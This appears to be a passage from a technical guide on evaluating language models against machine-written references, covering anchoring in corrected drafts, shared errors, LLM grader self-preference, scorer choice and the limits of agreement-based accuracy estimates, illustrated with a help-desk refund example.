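Correcting a draft can be faster than writing a reference from scratch. *A Recorded Debating Dataset* (2017) reports that starting from a speech recogniser's output can halve the time needed for a reference transcript without much loss of quality, but it warns of bias if the transcriber isn't conscientious. The underlying problem is *anchoring*, the tendency of people's judgments to stay close to a value they have already seen. For example, if a fluent draft says customers have 30 days, an expert may approve it without opening the terms.

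#### How far drafts pull the references

*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) was an early study measuring the effect with parsers, programs that label the grammar of a sentence. The researchers produced three sets of references for 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For one set, a person labelled each sentence from scratch and another person reviewed the labels. For the other two, people reviewed a parser's output, from Turbo in one set and RBG in the other.

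Five trained students did all the work in random roles, and the reviewers didn't know where the labels came from. To discourage passive approval, the reviewers had to mark every word as approved or corrected. The scores give the share of words that a parser linked and labelled correctly:

| References | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| A person's labels, reviewed | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's output, reviewed | 89.2% | 84.9% |
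| RBG's output, reviewed | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The parsers scored equally well against the human labels. Each gained 6 or 7 points when the references started from its own output, and between 2 and 3 points when they started from the other parser's. Starting from a different system's output therefore reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because the two parsers share some errors.

The corrected drafts were also worse. Where the versions differed, a student who hadn't worked on the sentence preferred the human labels in 57% to 64% of cases. The share was 74% to 85% where a reviewer had approved one parser's label and the other parser disagreed with it, but only 52% to 58% where both parsers agreed. The human labels weren't always better, so some of the parsers' gain may be deserved.

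Berzak and colleagues suggest that people review the labels on which several parsers agree and write the rest from scratch. This is riskier with language models, which often agree on a wrong answer. If two models both give 30 days, the expert sees the draft most likely to mislead.

*StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of anchoring in translation. It examined 24,220 Hindi translations that people at Amazon had corrected from an older system's drafts. Of these, 55% were closer to the older system's output, 24% were closer to a newer model's, and the rest were equally close to both. The study had no translations written from scratch for comparison, so part of the difference could exist without anchoring.

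Dhaipule and colleagues then trained the newer model in several ways and scored the results against corrected drafts. A version that learned to imitate the corrections gained 8.4 points on BLEU, the word-sequence measure, but the share of its translations that passed all seven quality checks rose by only 1.8 points. The version with the largest gain in quality, 14.9 points by a grader's count, scored a point lower on BLEU than the untrained model. Professional translators confirmed most of that gain on a smaller sample. The training partly explains the contrast, because one version learned to copy the corrections and the other was pushed away from them. Still, a team that relied on BLEU would not have chosen the version whose quality improved most.

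Drafts don't always save time either. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people labelled quotes from community discussions by theme, with or without a language model's suggestions. People who saw suggestions reported more confidence but weren't faster, although they had an extra question to answer. Their labels moved towards the model's, and the model scored significantly higher when those labels were used as the references. Themes are open to interpretation, so suggestions may have less influence when people are labelling facts they can look up.

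#### References that only look human

A reference with a label such as "human-annotated" may have started as a machine's draft. *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (2024) compared several speech recognisers against transcripts that people had made by correcting the output of one of them, Whisper. The two people who corrected each transcript watched for Whisper's typical errors, such as leaving out repeated words, but the comparison may still favour Whisper.

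The same goes for two of the four "human" reference sets in the study by van Elburg and colleagues. Experts made these sets by editing deployed assistants' answers, and the paper doesn't name the models behind those assistants. If those models were related to GPT-4o, which wrote the synthetic test, both tests may favour the same systems, and their agreement would overstate how well the synthetic test works.

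#### When drafts are the only affordable option

The damage depends on how many wrong drafts the experts correct. The table below shows the effect for two systems, assuming that experts are equally likely to catch any wrong draft. The help-desk assistant gets 30.5% of its drafts wrong. The vendor's replacement from the earlier example is right on 80% of questions and makes independent errors.

| Wrong drafts that experts correct | Current assistant's score | Replacement's score |
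|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 58% |
| Half | 79% | 69% |
| 80% | 73% | 76% |
| All | 69.5% | 80% |

Even if the experts correct half of the wrong drafts, the team will choose the worse system. To estimate what share of wrong drafts its experts correct, the team can slip in drafts with deliberately altered facts, such as a 21-day refund period, and count the corrections. These planted errors may be easier to spot than the assistant's real ones, so the estimate is probably too high.

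A change in procedure can also reduce anchoring. In *Don't Count on ASR to Transcribe for You*, Levit, Huang and colleagues (2017) had one group of people propose transcripts and another pick the best. They report better results than with the usual correction of machine drafts. The help-desk team could similarly have two employees answer separately and a third choose between their answers. If the team only has the resources to check drafts, the expert should write down the refund period before seeing the draft, or at least record the clause that supports each fact. The draft should come from a model unrelated to any system in the test.

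### Better evidence for a model that writes references

When a model has to write the references, giving it new information helps more than giving it new instructions. Telling it to be careful, for example, doesn't supply a company's refund period.

A different temperature doesn't either. At temperature T, the software raises the probability of each possible next word to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

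new p(y) = p(y)^(1/T) / Σ p(z)^(1/T)

Here p(y) is the probability of word y at temperature 1, and the sum covers all possible words z. If the model gives "30" a probability of 90% and "14" the other 10%, then "30" gets 99% at temperature 0.5 and 75% at temperature 2. Temperature never changes the order of the probabilities, so raising it can make a favoured wrong answer less frequent but can't make the right answer the most likely one. Tan and colleagues drew their 15 samples per question at temperature 0.5, so some of the errors they found in every sample would probably be missing from some samples at a higher temperature, but the wrong answers would still be the most likely.

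Evidence can change the model's answer. With the current terms in its prompt, even the assistant's own model will probably write 14 days. Better evidence removes shared errors caused by a failed search or a missing or outdated page.

The model can still misread the page, as it can in tests generated from a company's files. If the terms allow 14 days for monthly plans and 30 for annual ones, the model may mix up the two in both the reference and the answer being graded. It may also ignore the page and repeat what it learned in training. The main work is finding the right page for each question. A person may have to do that for customers' questions, but can then check the reference against the page in a few seconds.

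### Another developer's model

Using a model from another developer removes the errors that only the assistant's model makes, but many shared errors may remain, as the leaderboard comparisons showed. A second model given the old manual will also write 30 days, and a model without any document may answer 30 because that is a common refund period elsewhere. The team should therefore combine this option with better evidence. It will also have to pay another supplier and, often, get permission to send company documents to it.

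A second experiment by Tan and colleagues suggests what kind of model to choose. They trained a small network to recognise wrong answers from the internal activity of a language model as it processed them. For errors that Qwen2.5-7B repeated in every sample on science questions, the detector scored 0.825 when it used only Qwen2.5-7B's own activity, where guessing would score 0.5. Drawing on a second model improved it:

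| Second model | Same family as Qwen2.5-7B | Detector's score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Yes | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | No | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Yes | 0.869 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 0.879 |

Using a model from a different family improved results by about 0.01, and using a much larger model improved them by about 0.03. The test covered error detection rather than reference writing, and used one model on one dataset, but it suggests that a small unrelated model is a poor choice.

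If the evaluation compares several systems, the model that writes the references should be unrelated to all of them. Otherwise, any system related to it may gain an advantage over the rest.

### Several models combined

A majority vote among models from different developers removes errors that only a few of them make. If the correct answer is 14 days and five of seven models give it, the reference will be right. But the models may all agree on a wrong answer if they all use an outdated manual.

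*Silencer* proposes a more elaborate repair for tests in which the models also write the questions. It has four steps:

1. **Shared attributes.** Each model lists ways in which questions can vary, such as topic or number of reasoning steps. Every model then sees all the lists, merges the best entries and writes its questions from the merged list. This keeps a model from choosing only subjects that suit it.
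2. **Cross-paraphrase.** For each question, the software picks one of the models at random to reword it without changing its meaning, so that no test has a single model's style.
3. **Label calibration.** All the models answer each question. The model that wrote the question reads their answers and reasoning, then decides on the final reference.
4. **Weighted ensemble.** The software draws the final test from all the models' questions and takes more from the tests that seem least biased.

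The weights in the last step start out equal and don't require any human answers. The software calculates each model's weighted average score over all the tests, then checks how well the models' scores on each test correlate with those averages. A test with a higher correlation gets more weight, and one with a negative correlation gets almost none. The software repeats this until the weights settle.

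Over three subjects and two ways of generating tests, average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009. The correlation between models' scores on the generated tests and on human benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833. For the main way of generating tests, *Silencer* reports the effect of adding the steps one after another, which gives these averages over the three subjects:

| Repair | Average self-bias |
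|---|---|
| None | 0.104 |
| Attributes, paraphrase and label calibration | 0.082 |
| The same, with the tests pooled equally | 0.016 |
| The same, with weights | 0.007 |

Pooling accounts for about two thirds of the improvement. The references themselves hardly got better. In mathematics, the share that o3-mini judged correct rose from 0.877 to 0.892, and for Gemini 2.0 Flash it fell slightly. One likely reason is that label calibration leaves the final decision to the model that made the mistake.

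#### What pooling leaves in place

When seven models each write a seventh of the test, each model is graded against its own mistakes in that seventh and the other models' mistakes in the rest. The advantage no longer goes to a single model, but the wrong references remain in the test.

For example, assume that 12% of every model's references are wrong and that a model repeats all of its own wrong answers but only 40% of the others'. Shared errors then add 12 points to its score on its own test. On the pooled test they add

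12 × (1/7 + 6/7 × 0.4) = 5.8 points.

With more models, the figure falls toward 4.8 points but never below it, because those 4.8 points come from errors the models share.

*Self-bias* is a poor measure of this remainder because it compares models with one another. If the seven models that wrote the test were also the only reference models, their average self-bias on the pooled test would be zero, however many references were wrong. *Silencer* drew its reference models from a group of 16 that included the test writers, so the 0.009 shows that the writers had little advantage over the group. If all 16 wrongly answered 30 days, every score would rise and self-bias would hardly change. Pooling therefore works much better for ranking models than for measuring how often one of them is right.

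The full repair uses about 30% more tokens and needs access to several developers' models. Equal pooling left a self-bias of 0.031 with three models and 0.008 with seven. With three models, weighting made almost no difference because the weights were poorly estimated.

The help-desk team has customers' questions, so it doesn't need shared attributes or paraphrases. It can use several models to help choose which questions its experts answer. An expert uses the terms to answer the questions on which the models disagree. The expert also answers a random sample of the questions on which they agree, again from the terms and without seeing the models' answers, because otherwise an answer that all the models gave, such as 30 days, would enter the answer key unchecked.

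## Choosing how to score answers against a reference

A scorer compares a system's answers with the references. The match formula assumed a scorer that recognises a correct answer in any wording. Most scorers miss some correct answers because of their wording, and some give extra credit to the system that wrote the references.

### Counting shared words

ROUGE-L is based on the longest word sequence that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose the help-desk team's reference is the assistant's own wrong answer, "Refunds are available within 30 days of purchase with a valid receipt." In the test, the assistant writes the same sentence without "valid". All 11 words of the tested answer appear in the same order in the 12-word reference.

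precision = shared words / words in the answer = 11/11 = 1

recall = shared words / words in the reference = 11/12 = 0.917

ROUGE-L = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.96

The vendor's replacement responds, "You can get your money back up to 14 days after buying." This is correct, but the only word it shares with the reference is "days". Precision and recall are both 1/12, so the score is 0.08.

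The obvious remedy is to correct the reference. If an expert changes "30" to "14" and leaves the rest of the sentence alone, the scores become:

| Tested answer | Reference with 30 days | Reference with 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's answer, 30 days (wrong) | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Replacement's answer, 14 days (right) | 0.08 | 0.17 |

The wrong answer still scores five times as high as the right one, because ROUGE-L gives the refund period the same weight as the word "of" and the assistant matches 10 of the reference's 12 words. This is another reason to be careful with machine drafts. If an expert fixes only the facts, the machine's wording stays in the reference and raises the machine's word-overlap score.

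ROUGE-1, which ignores word order, gives the same four scores here. At the default pass mark of 0.8 in Google's agent kit, the wrong answer would pass and the right one would fail, whichever reference was used.

### Embedding similarity

Embeddings handle paraphrase better, since "get your money back" and "refund" can get similar vectors. But a changed number may barely change the vector, as with the two refund sentences earlier. Shared wording still raises the score, because texts with the same words in the same order get nearly the same vector. As shown earlier, under any cosine similarity, two systems on average score at least as well against their own outputs as against each other's.

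An answer can have a high cosine similarity to a reference without following from it. In *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to summarise people's replies to 11,515 questions on Reddit's AskReddit forum into reference answers. Four small open models then answered the same questions, and each model's answers had an average cosine similarity to the references above 99%. But a separate classifier found that 86–90% of the answers neither followed from their references nor contradicted them.

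One question was about the strangest unsolved mystery. The reference answer listed several, including the Bermuda Triangle, the Dyatlov Pass deaths and a missing TV remote. Gemma 2 9B answered with Amelia Earhart's disappearance, which wasn't in the reference, but scored 99.52%. Another model answered a question about workplace vocabulary with only a list of words and still scored 97.95%.

Krishnappa and colleagues interpret the 99% as a sign that the models kept the meaning while changing the words. But the figure may reflect the scale more than the answers. They averaged the word vectors of a general-purpose language model, and such averages often point in nearly the same direction whatever the text is about. Comparing each answer with the reference for a different question would show how much of the 99% depends on the content. A help-desk team can run a similar check on its own embedding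 model by scoring some correct paraphrases and some answers with one altered fact. If the two groups' scores overlap, the team can't rely on similarity to separate correct answers from wrong ones.

The choice of measure also affected the ranking. Llama 3.1 8B, which had written the references, ranked first of the four models on BLEU-1, a measure of single-word overlap, but second to Mistral 7B on ROUGE and cosine similarity. Llama may have led on BLEU-1 because the references used its own wording, but BLEU also penalises short answers, and Llama's were wordier than most.

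### Graders with and without a correct reference

A grader can recognize that "get your money back" means a refund and that 14 differs from 30. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a grader's verdicts depend on the reference it receives. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full answers, on topics such as lease accounting, and spent about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a public benchmark.

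GPT-4 wrote the reference answers that MT-Bench provides for those 40 questions. The researchers checked them and found that 15 were faulty. Some were wrong, and others reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. The researchers corrected these 15 before going further.

Six models, from Gemma 2 2B to GPT-4o, then answered all 200 questions, and three people labelled each of the 1,200 answers. The labellers had the human-written reference and had to mark an answer wrong if any part of it was wrong. The analysis leaves out the 14% of cases where they reached no clear verdict.

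Five of the six models also served as graders. In *single grading*, the grader decides whether one answer is correct. In *pairwise grading*, it must pick the correct answer from a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. The researchers showed it each pair in both orders and counted a tie if its choice changed.

They measured agreement between graders and people with *Cohen's kappa*:

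kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often a grader and the experts would agree if each kept its overall mix of labels but assigned them at random. If they agree on 93% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.93 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.86. If they agree on only 58%, kappa is 0.16.

The researchers sorted the questions by whether the grader had answered them correctly itself. These are the kappas for the strongest grader and for Qwen 2.5 7B, a small one:

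| Grader and task | Grader's own answer was | No reference | Grader's own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, pairwise | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o, pairwise | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o, single | Right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o, single | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, pairwise | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, pairwise | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
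| Qwen 2.5 7B, single | Right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, single | Wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

GPT-4o's pairwise verdicts on questions it had answered wrongly were little better than chance when it used its own references. When it used human references, they were nearly as good as its verdicts on questions it could answer. Human references raised the overall agreement of all five graders in both tasks.

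The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones could answer more of the finance questions. But no grader, however capable, can answer a question about private company information it hasn't been given, such as a refund period.

#### A weak grader with good references

Krumdick and colleagues say that a small grader with human references can do better than a large one without them. The single-grading results in the table support this. Qwen with human references reached 0.54 and 0.56, compared with 0.52 and 0.13 for GPT-4o with its own references.

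In the pairwise results, GPT-4o with its own references did better on the questions it could answer (0.86 against Qwen's 0.78) and far worse on the rest (0.16 against 0.63). The comparison is rough because the two graders could answer different sets of questions. A team with a limited budget should still probably spend it on correct references before paying for a stronger grader.

#### What makes a reference useful

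In another comparison, the researchers used only the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, so its human-verified answers could serve as references. They also tried references taken from other questions, and human references edited to be wrong while keeping the same style.

| Reference | Kappa with the experts, all five graders |
|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o's, verified as correct | 0.61 |
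| From another question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Subtly wrong | 0.21 |

Verified machine references did about as well as human ones, given margins of error of ±0.06 to ±0.08. A plausible but wrong reference was much worse than none, while an irrelevant one did no clear harm.

The edited references did harm mainly by leading graders to reject correct answers. Few of the tested answers contained the same planted mistake, so these references behaved like ones whose errors were independent of the errors in the answers. A self-generated reference can also lead the grader to approve wrong answers that contain the same error as the reference.

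A team can therefore let a model draft its references, provided that someone actually checks them. University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues that showed the anchoring problem described earlier. People who saw a system's assessment before forming their own usually accepted it, even when it was wrong.

#### Simpler measures on the same pairs

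Krumdick and colleagues also ran the pairwise task with simpler scorers. BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR (another word-overlap measure) and five embedding models chose whichever answer was closer to the human reference. Five *reward models*, which developers train to predict the answers people prefer, chose without a reference. Every language-model grader with a human reference beat all of these methods, but some graders without a reference did no better than the word-overlap measures that had one.

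### When a grader's own answers help

By contrast, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Do Before You Judge* that a grader answer the question itself and use its answer as the reference when nothing better is available. They tested 11 graders on 21 tasks, including mathematics, multiple-choice questions and writing. The graded answers came from three other models, which were generally weaker than the graders.

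They wanted to know whether a model that can answer a question can also judge other models' answers to it. Graders tend to approve too much, which complicates the comparison. On MMLU Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, Mistral Large 2 approved 22 percentage points more answers than were correct. A grader like that looks good whenever the tested answer happens to be right. The study therefore used a *partial correlation*, which relates the grader's success at answering to its success at judging after removing the effect of whether the tested answer was right:

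partial correlation = (r_GJ − r_GA × r_JA) / √[(1 − r_GA²)(1 − r_JA²)]

G records whether the grader answered the question correctly, J whether it judged the tested answer correctly, and A whether the tested answer was correct. Each r is the ordinary correlation between two of these variables.

Without references, the partial correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 grader-dataset combinations and never reached 0.5. When the graders used their own answers as references, the correlation rose by about 0.35 on average and exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33.

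This means a grader's success at answering becomes a better guide to how well it will judge, which is useful when choosing a grader, but it doesn't show that the verdicts become more accurate. Suppose a grader approves an answer exactly when it matches its own. Its verdicts are all correct when its own answer is right, but otherwise it rejects every correct answer and approves any that repeats its mistake. Such a grader's success at judging would be closely linked to its success at answering, partly because its wrong references would make its judgments worse.

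Accuracy needs separate evidence. Lin and colleagues scored verdicts with F1, which combines the share of approved answers that were correct with the share of correct answers that the grader approved. On MMLU Pro, F1 improved for graders that answered more than about half the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues expect the threshold to differ on other datasets and warn that a wrong reference can make a grader reject a correct answer.

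The two studies agree more than you would expect from their titles. When GPT-4o graded with its own references, its pairwise agreement with the experts rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it could answer and fell from 0.30 to 0.16 on the others. The overall effect depends on how many questions the grader can answer, which a team can't know without some correct answers.

Lin and colleagues also mostly kept the grader separate from the models it graded. At the help desk, the assistant's own model would be the grader, so it would probably approve the errors it repeats. Letting a grader answer first is a reasonable fallback when the grader is strong in the subject and unrelated to the system under test.

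### When a grader overrules the reference

All this assumes that graders follow the reference, but sometimes they don't. In one of the tests with edited references, the definitions of an annuity and a US retirement account had been swapped. GPT-4o pointed out the error and approved the correct answer.

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 graders would follow a wrong reference on four sets of factual questions. They replaced the correct reference with a wrong one and wrote answers matching each version for the graders to judge. They counted a verdict as accurate if it followed the reference, even when the reference was wrong. Some of the wrong references were plausible, while others were random answers of the same type, so the reference for a question about a goalkeeper might name someone who never played football.

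| Accuracy at following the reference, school science questions | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original reference, random-swap test | 98.5% | 97.6% |
| Random wrong reference | 49.8% | 95.3% |
| Original reference, plausible-swap test | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| Plausible wrong reference | 77.1% | 98.1% |

Most of the losses came from graders rejecting answers that matched an incorrect reference. This could look like a safeguard against errors in self-generated references, since a grader with the correct information would mark a shared error as wrong.

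The safeguard fails when the grader shares the reference's error, which is the case the help-desk team needs it for. When Lee and colleagues used a grader's own wrong answer as the reference, accuracy was almost the same as with the original reference. The graders overruled errors that conflicted with their own answers and accepted errors they shared. If the assistant's model grades its own 30-day answer against its own 30-day reference, nothing would lead it to mark the answer wrong.

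A team with good references risks having the grader overrule them. A grader that would itself answer 30 days may reject a correct answer of 14 days even when the reference is also 14 days. The danger is probably smaller for facts known only to one company, because the drops were largest for stable, well-known facts and small for facts that change quickly.

Changing the prompt only partly helped GPT-4o. With random wrong references on the science questions, its accuracy fell by 49 points under the standard prompt and by 34 when the prompt put more stress on following the reference. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66 points. Models with built-in reasoning did much better. Qwen3 30B lost 49 points on the same test with reasoning off and 14 with it on.

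Lee and colleagues conclude that greater model capacity doesn't remove the problem. That is fair for the older models they compared at different sizes, but GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points in the main results. Such a grader suits a team whose references are correct, but it will follow a wrong reference just as closely.

### Self-preference

The clearest early evidence of self-preference comes from scorers that use a language model's probabilities directly. BARTScore, for example, asks how likely the model BART would have been to write the tested text:

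score = Σ log p(word | earlier words, supplied text)

The supplied text is either the source document or a human reference, and the sum runs over the words of the tested text. A model mostly writes words to which it assigns high probability, so such a scorer gives higher scores to its own model's text almost by construction.

*LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (Liu, Moosavi and Lin, 2023) compared 20 scorers of this type on summaries of news articles by BART, T5, GPT-2, GPT-3 and other models of the time. The scorers tended to give higher scores to summaries from the same model they used, especially when the scorer's version of the model matched the summariser's in size and additional training. This bias was weaker when the scorer had a human reference than when it had only the article. Some scorers also gave longer summaries higher scores, so bias towards a model's own text doesn't explain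 every high score.

A similar pattern appears with modern graders, which give a verdict in words. In a study by Krumdick and colleagues, graders approved wrong answers more often, on average, when they had written those answers themselves. This held for every type of reference, but the gap was especially large when the grader had no reference or used its own. Human references reduced both the errors and the gap.

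A grader may favor its own answers because their style is familiar or because it judges them correct. A grader that got a question wrong often accepts the same wrong answer when it sees it again. Telling these causes apart takes a statistical comparison with people's ratings, but a correct reference helps in either case. Verified machine references still need some caution because they can keep the wording of the model that wrote them even when they are correct. Krumdick and colleagues leave open how much bias that wording brings back.

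### Keeping the grader independent of the system

Choosing a grader from another developer reduces self-preference, but the system can still depend on its grader by sharing its model family, prompts or training signals. Dietz's 2026 position paper, *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, treats independence between the two as a precondition for a meaningful score.

Dietz is most concerned with systems that contain a grader. Developers now use graders inside their products to reorder search results, choose between draft answers or filter training data. If the help-desk assistant writes three drafts and sends the one a grader scores highest, an evaluation with the same grader partly measures whether the selection step works. Dietz compares this to defining the relevant documents as the top 20 results of BM25, a classic search method. BM25 would then get a perfect score regardless of how good its results were.

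A built-in grader may really improve the product. Dietz cites a case in which reordering search results with a grader also improved them by human judgment. But the same grader can no longer measure the improvement fairly. A study that validated the grader on last year's systems, before they contained graders, doesn't show whether it works on this year's. Dietz therefore recommends new human judgments in every round of evaluation.

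Dietz supports the argument with citations but no new experiment, so it doesn't show how large the distortion is. Still, a small team can take the precaution with little work by adding a column for the grader to its record of what the tested answers and the references share. The column can list the grader's model, its prompt and any use of the grader inside the assistant.

An independent grader still can't make up for a reference that isn't independent, because it will usually approve a shared error. The refund question shows how the two choices interact when the assistant wrongly answers 30 days:

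| Reference | Grader uses the assistant's model | Independent grader |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days, written by the assistant | Almost certainly approves | Probably approves |
| 14 days, taken from the terms | Probably rejects, but may overrule the reference | Rejects, unless it shares the 30-day belief |

Changing the reference matters more than changing the grader, so a team that can make only one improvement should take the reference's 14-day figure from the terms.

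### Matching the scorer to the answer

A good rule is to use the simplest scorer that can identify a correct answer, and to use a grader only for decisions that simpler scorers can't make.

| Type of answer | Scorer | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Number, date, order number or option letter | Exact match | Treat "14 days", "fourteen days" and "two weeks" as the same |
| One fact inside a sentence | Extract the fact, then use exact match | Check the extraction on a sample |
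| Code or a database query | Run it and check the result | Someone other than the tested model writes the checks |
| Explanation with several facts | Independent grader that checks each required fact | Store the accepted value with each fact |
| Tone, style or advice with many good answers | People, or an independent grader that people have checked | Don't treat one reference as the only good answer |
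| Output before and after an update | Word overlap or embedding similarity | Report it as similarity, never as accuracy |

For the refund question, software can extract the number of days from each answer and compare it with 14. The assistant's sentence then scores 0 and the replacement's scores 1, regardless of wording.

A longer answer needs more than one check, because an answer with several correct facts could get a good overall score despite giving the wrong refund period. Dietz proposes lists of required facts, with which the grader answers a narrow question about each fact, such as whether the answer gives 14 days as the limit. A person can review each verdict in seconds, and the team can decide in advance that a wrong refund period fails the whole answer.

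## Testing an existing evaluation for inflated scores

A team that takes over an evaluation usually knows the score but not how much of it comes from shared errors. The checks below are ordered from quickest to slowest. Rerunning a model may take an hour, while collecting people's ratings of several systems can take weeks.

### Rerunning the reference generator

An evaluator can measure the reference generator's self-agreement by running about 200 of the test questions through the procedure that wrote the references, then scoring the new answers as if they came from a new system. Using new random seeds and switching off any cache ensures that the answers are newly generated.

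At the help desk, the result is about 88%. Suppose a colleague rebuilds the assistant on the same model with a shorter prompt, and the new version scores 87%. Repeating the reference generator's answers would score about the same, so you can't tell from the score whether the new version is accurate or just repeats those answers. A perfect assistant would score only 69.5%, because the scorer would mark it wrong wherever the reference is wrong.

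A score near the generator's own level is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove inflation, because any accurate system will score near that level if the references are 98% correct. A score far below that level doesn't show that the evaluation is sound, since the vendor's replacement scores only 58% although it answers 80% of the questions correctly. A generator that normally runs with its randomness switched off needs it switched on for this check, or the rerun will score 100%.

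The same check can show where references of unknown origin came from. If references labeled "expert answers" share far more wording with one model's new answers than with other models', the experts probably started from that model's drafts. Every model needs the same documents for this comparison, because a model that quotes a manual will resemble an expert who quoted it, even if the expert never saw the model's drafts.

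### Crossing the systems and the references

With two systems, a team can have each one write references for the same questions, then score both systems against both sets. For the current assistant and the vendor's replacement, the table might look like this:

| Tested system | Assistant's references | Replacement's references |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Replacement | 0.58 | 0.86 |

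The self-scores on the diagonal average 0.87, which is 0.29 above the cross-score. A positive gap alone means little, because the self-labelling proof guarantees one on average for any two systems that answer differently. But this gap is large enough to prove that something is inflated. Where two answers differ, at most one of them can be right, so

average accuracy ≤ (1 + cross-score) / 2 = (1 + 0.58) / 2 = 0.79.

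The average self-score is 0.87, so the self-scores overstate accuracy by at least 8 points on average. (This assumes one correct answer per question and a scorer that recognises it in any wording.)

The table can't show which system is better. Under exact match, both cross-scores count the questions on which the two systems give the same answer. The cross-scores are identical if each system has one stored answer per question, and differ only by chance if the references and the tested answers come from separate runs. The systems agree on 1,160 of the 2,000 questions and differ on 840. If the assistant is right on 600 of those 840 and the replacement is right on the other 240, the assistant is 18 points more accurate. If those two numbers are swapped, the replacement is 18 points more accurate. The table is the same in both cases, and the assistant's slightly higher self-score only means that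 it repeats its own answers a little more often.

Some scorers give unequal cross-scores. For instance, a grader may give a different score when the two texts are swapped, but the difference doesn't show which text is correct.

The team needs a third source of reference answers, one whose errors are independent of both systems' errors. With correct reference answers drawn from the company's terms, the assistant would score about 0.70 and the replacement 0.80, which would settle the question. If the team also has a human benchmark and several models that write tests, it can calculate the self-bias measures from *Silencer* and *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*.

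### Why a third model can't replace the facts

An evaluator might be tempted to use a third model as the third source and estimate each source's accuracy from which sources agree. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a well-known statistical method for estimating how often observers err when nobody knows the true answers. Its data included five anaesthetists' ratings of patients' fitness for surgery.

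The method usually starts by treating the majority answer as provisionally true. It then estimates how often each observer gives each wrong answer, and uses those error rates to recalculate the probability that each possible answer is true, giving more weight to observers who seem reliable. It repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) describes this as "a popularity contest for labels".

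Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, explain why estimating observers' error rates takes at least three observers. For yes-or-no answers, each observer has two unknown error rates, and the share of true yeses is one more unknown. With two observers there are five unknowns, but the four possible combinations of answers give only three independent frequencies. With three observers there are seven unknowns and seven independent frequencies, which is enough to solve for them.

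These methods work only if the observers' answers are independent of one another once the truth is known, an assumption stated in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019). Shared errors violate that assumption.

A simple version shows how badly this can go. Take questions with two possible answers, and suppose each system is equally accurate whichever answer is true. Write g₁₂ for how often systems 1 and 2 agree, and a₁ for the accuracy of system 1. If errors are independent and every system beats chance, then

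(2a₁ − 1)² = (2g₁₂ − 1)(2g₁₃ − 1) / (2g₂₃ − 1).

Now let the assistant and a sibling from the same developer each be right 70% of the time. They share most of their errors and agree on 90% of questions, where independent errors would give 58%. The replacement is right 80% of the time, makes independent errors and agrees with each of them on 62%. The formula then gives these results:

| System | True accuracy | Accuracy inferred from agreement |
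|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 70% | 95% |
| Its sibling | 70% | 95% |
| Replacement | 80% | 63% |

The best system comes last because it doesn't make the others' mistakes. Walter and Irwig warned decades ago that an observer can look less skilful only because the others' errors are correlated. In their example, three radiologists read chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. By the model's estimates, one reader missed 36% of cases and the other two missed about 25% each. The first reader may have been worse, or the other two may have shared errors.

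Dawid and Skene's method helps little with real models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a test in which nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Each item had labels from 100 people. On the main dataset, Dawid and Skene's method was right on 70.7% of items and a majority vote on 72.0%. The method did slightly better than the vote on one of the other datasets. When all nine models agreed on the main dataset, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

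Kohli measures the loss of information with a formula from survey statistics. If k voters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent voters. Here ρ was 0.391, so nine models were worth 2.2. Choosing them from different families didn't help much, since the three most correlated pairs all crossed family lines. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an even higher correlation, 0.56, among GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 when the three judged pairs of answers. In the Colombian law test, Manrique and colleagues found that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

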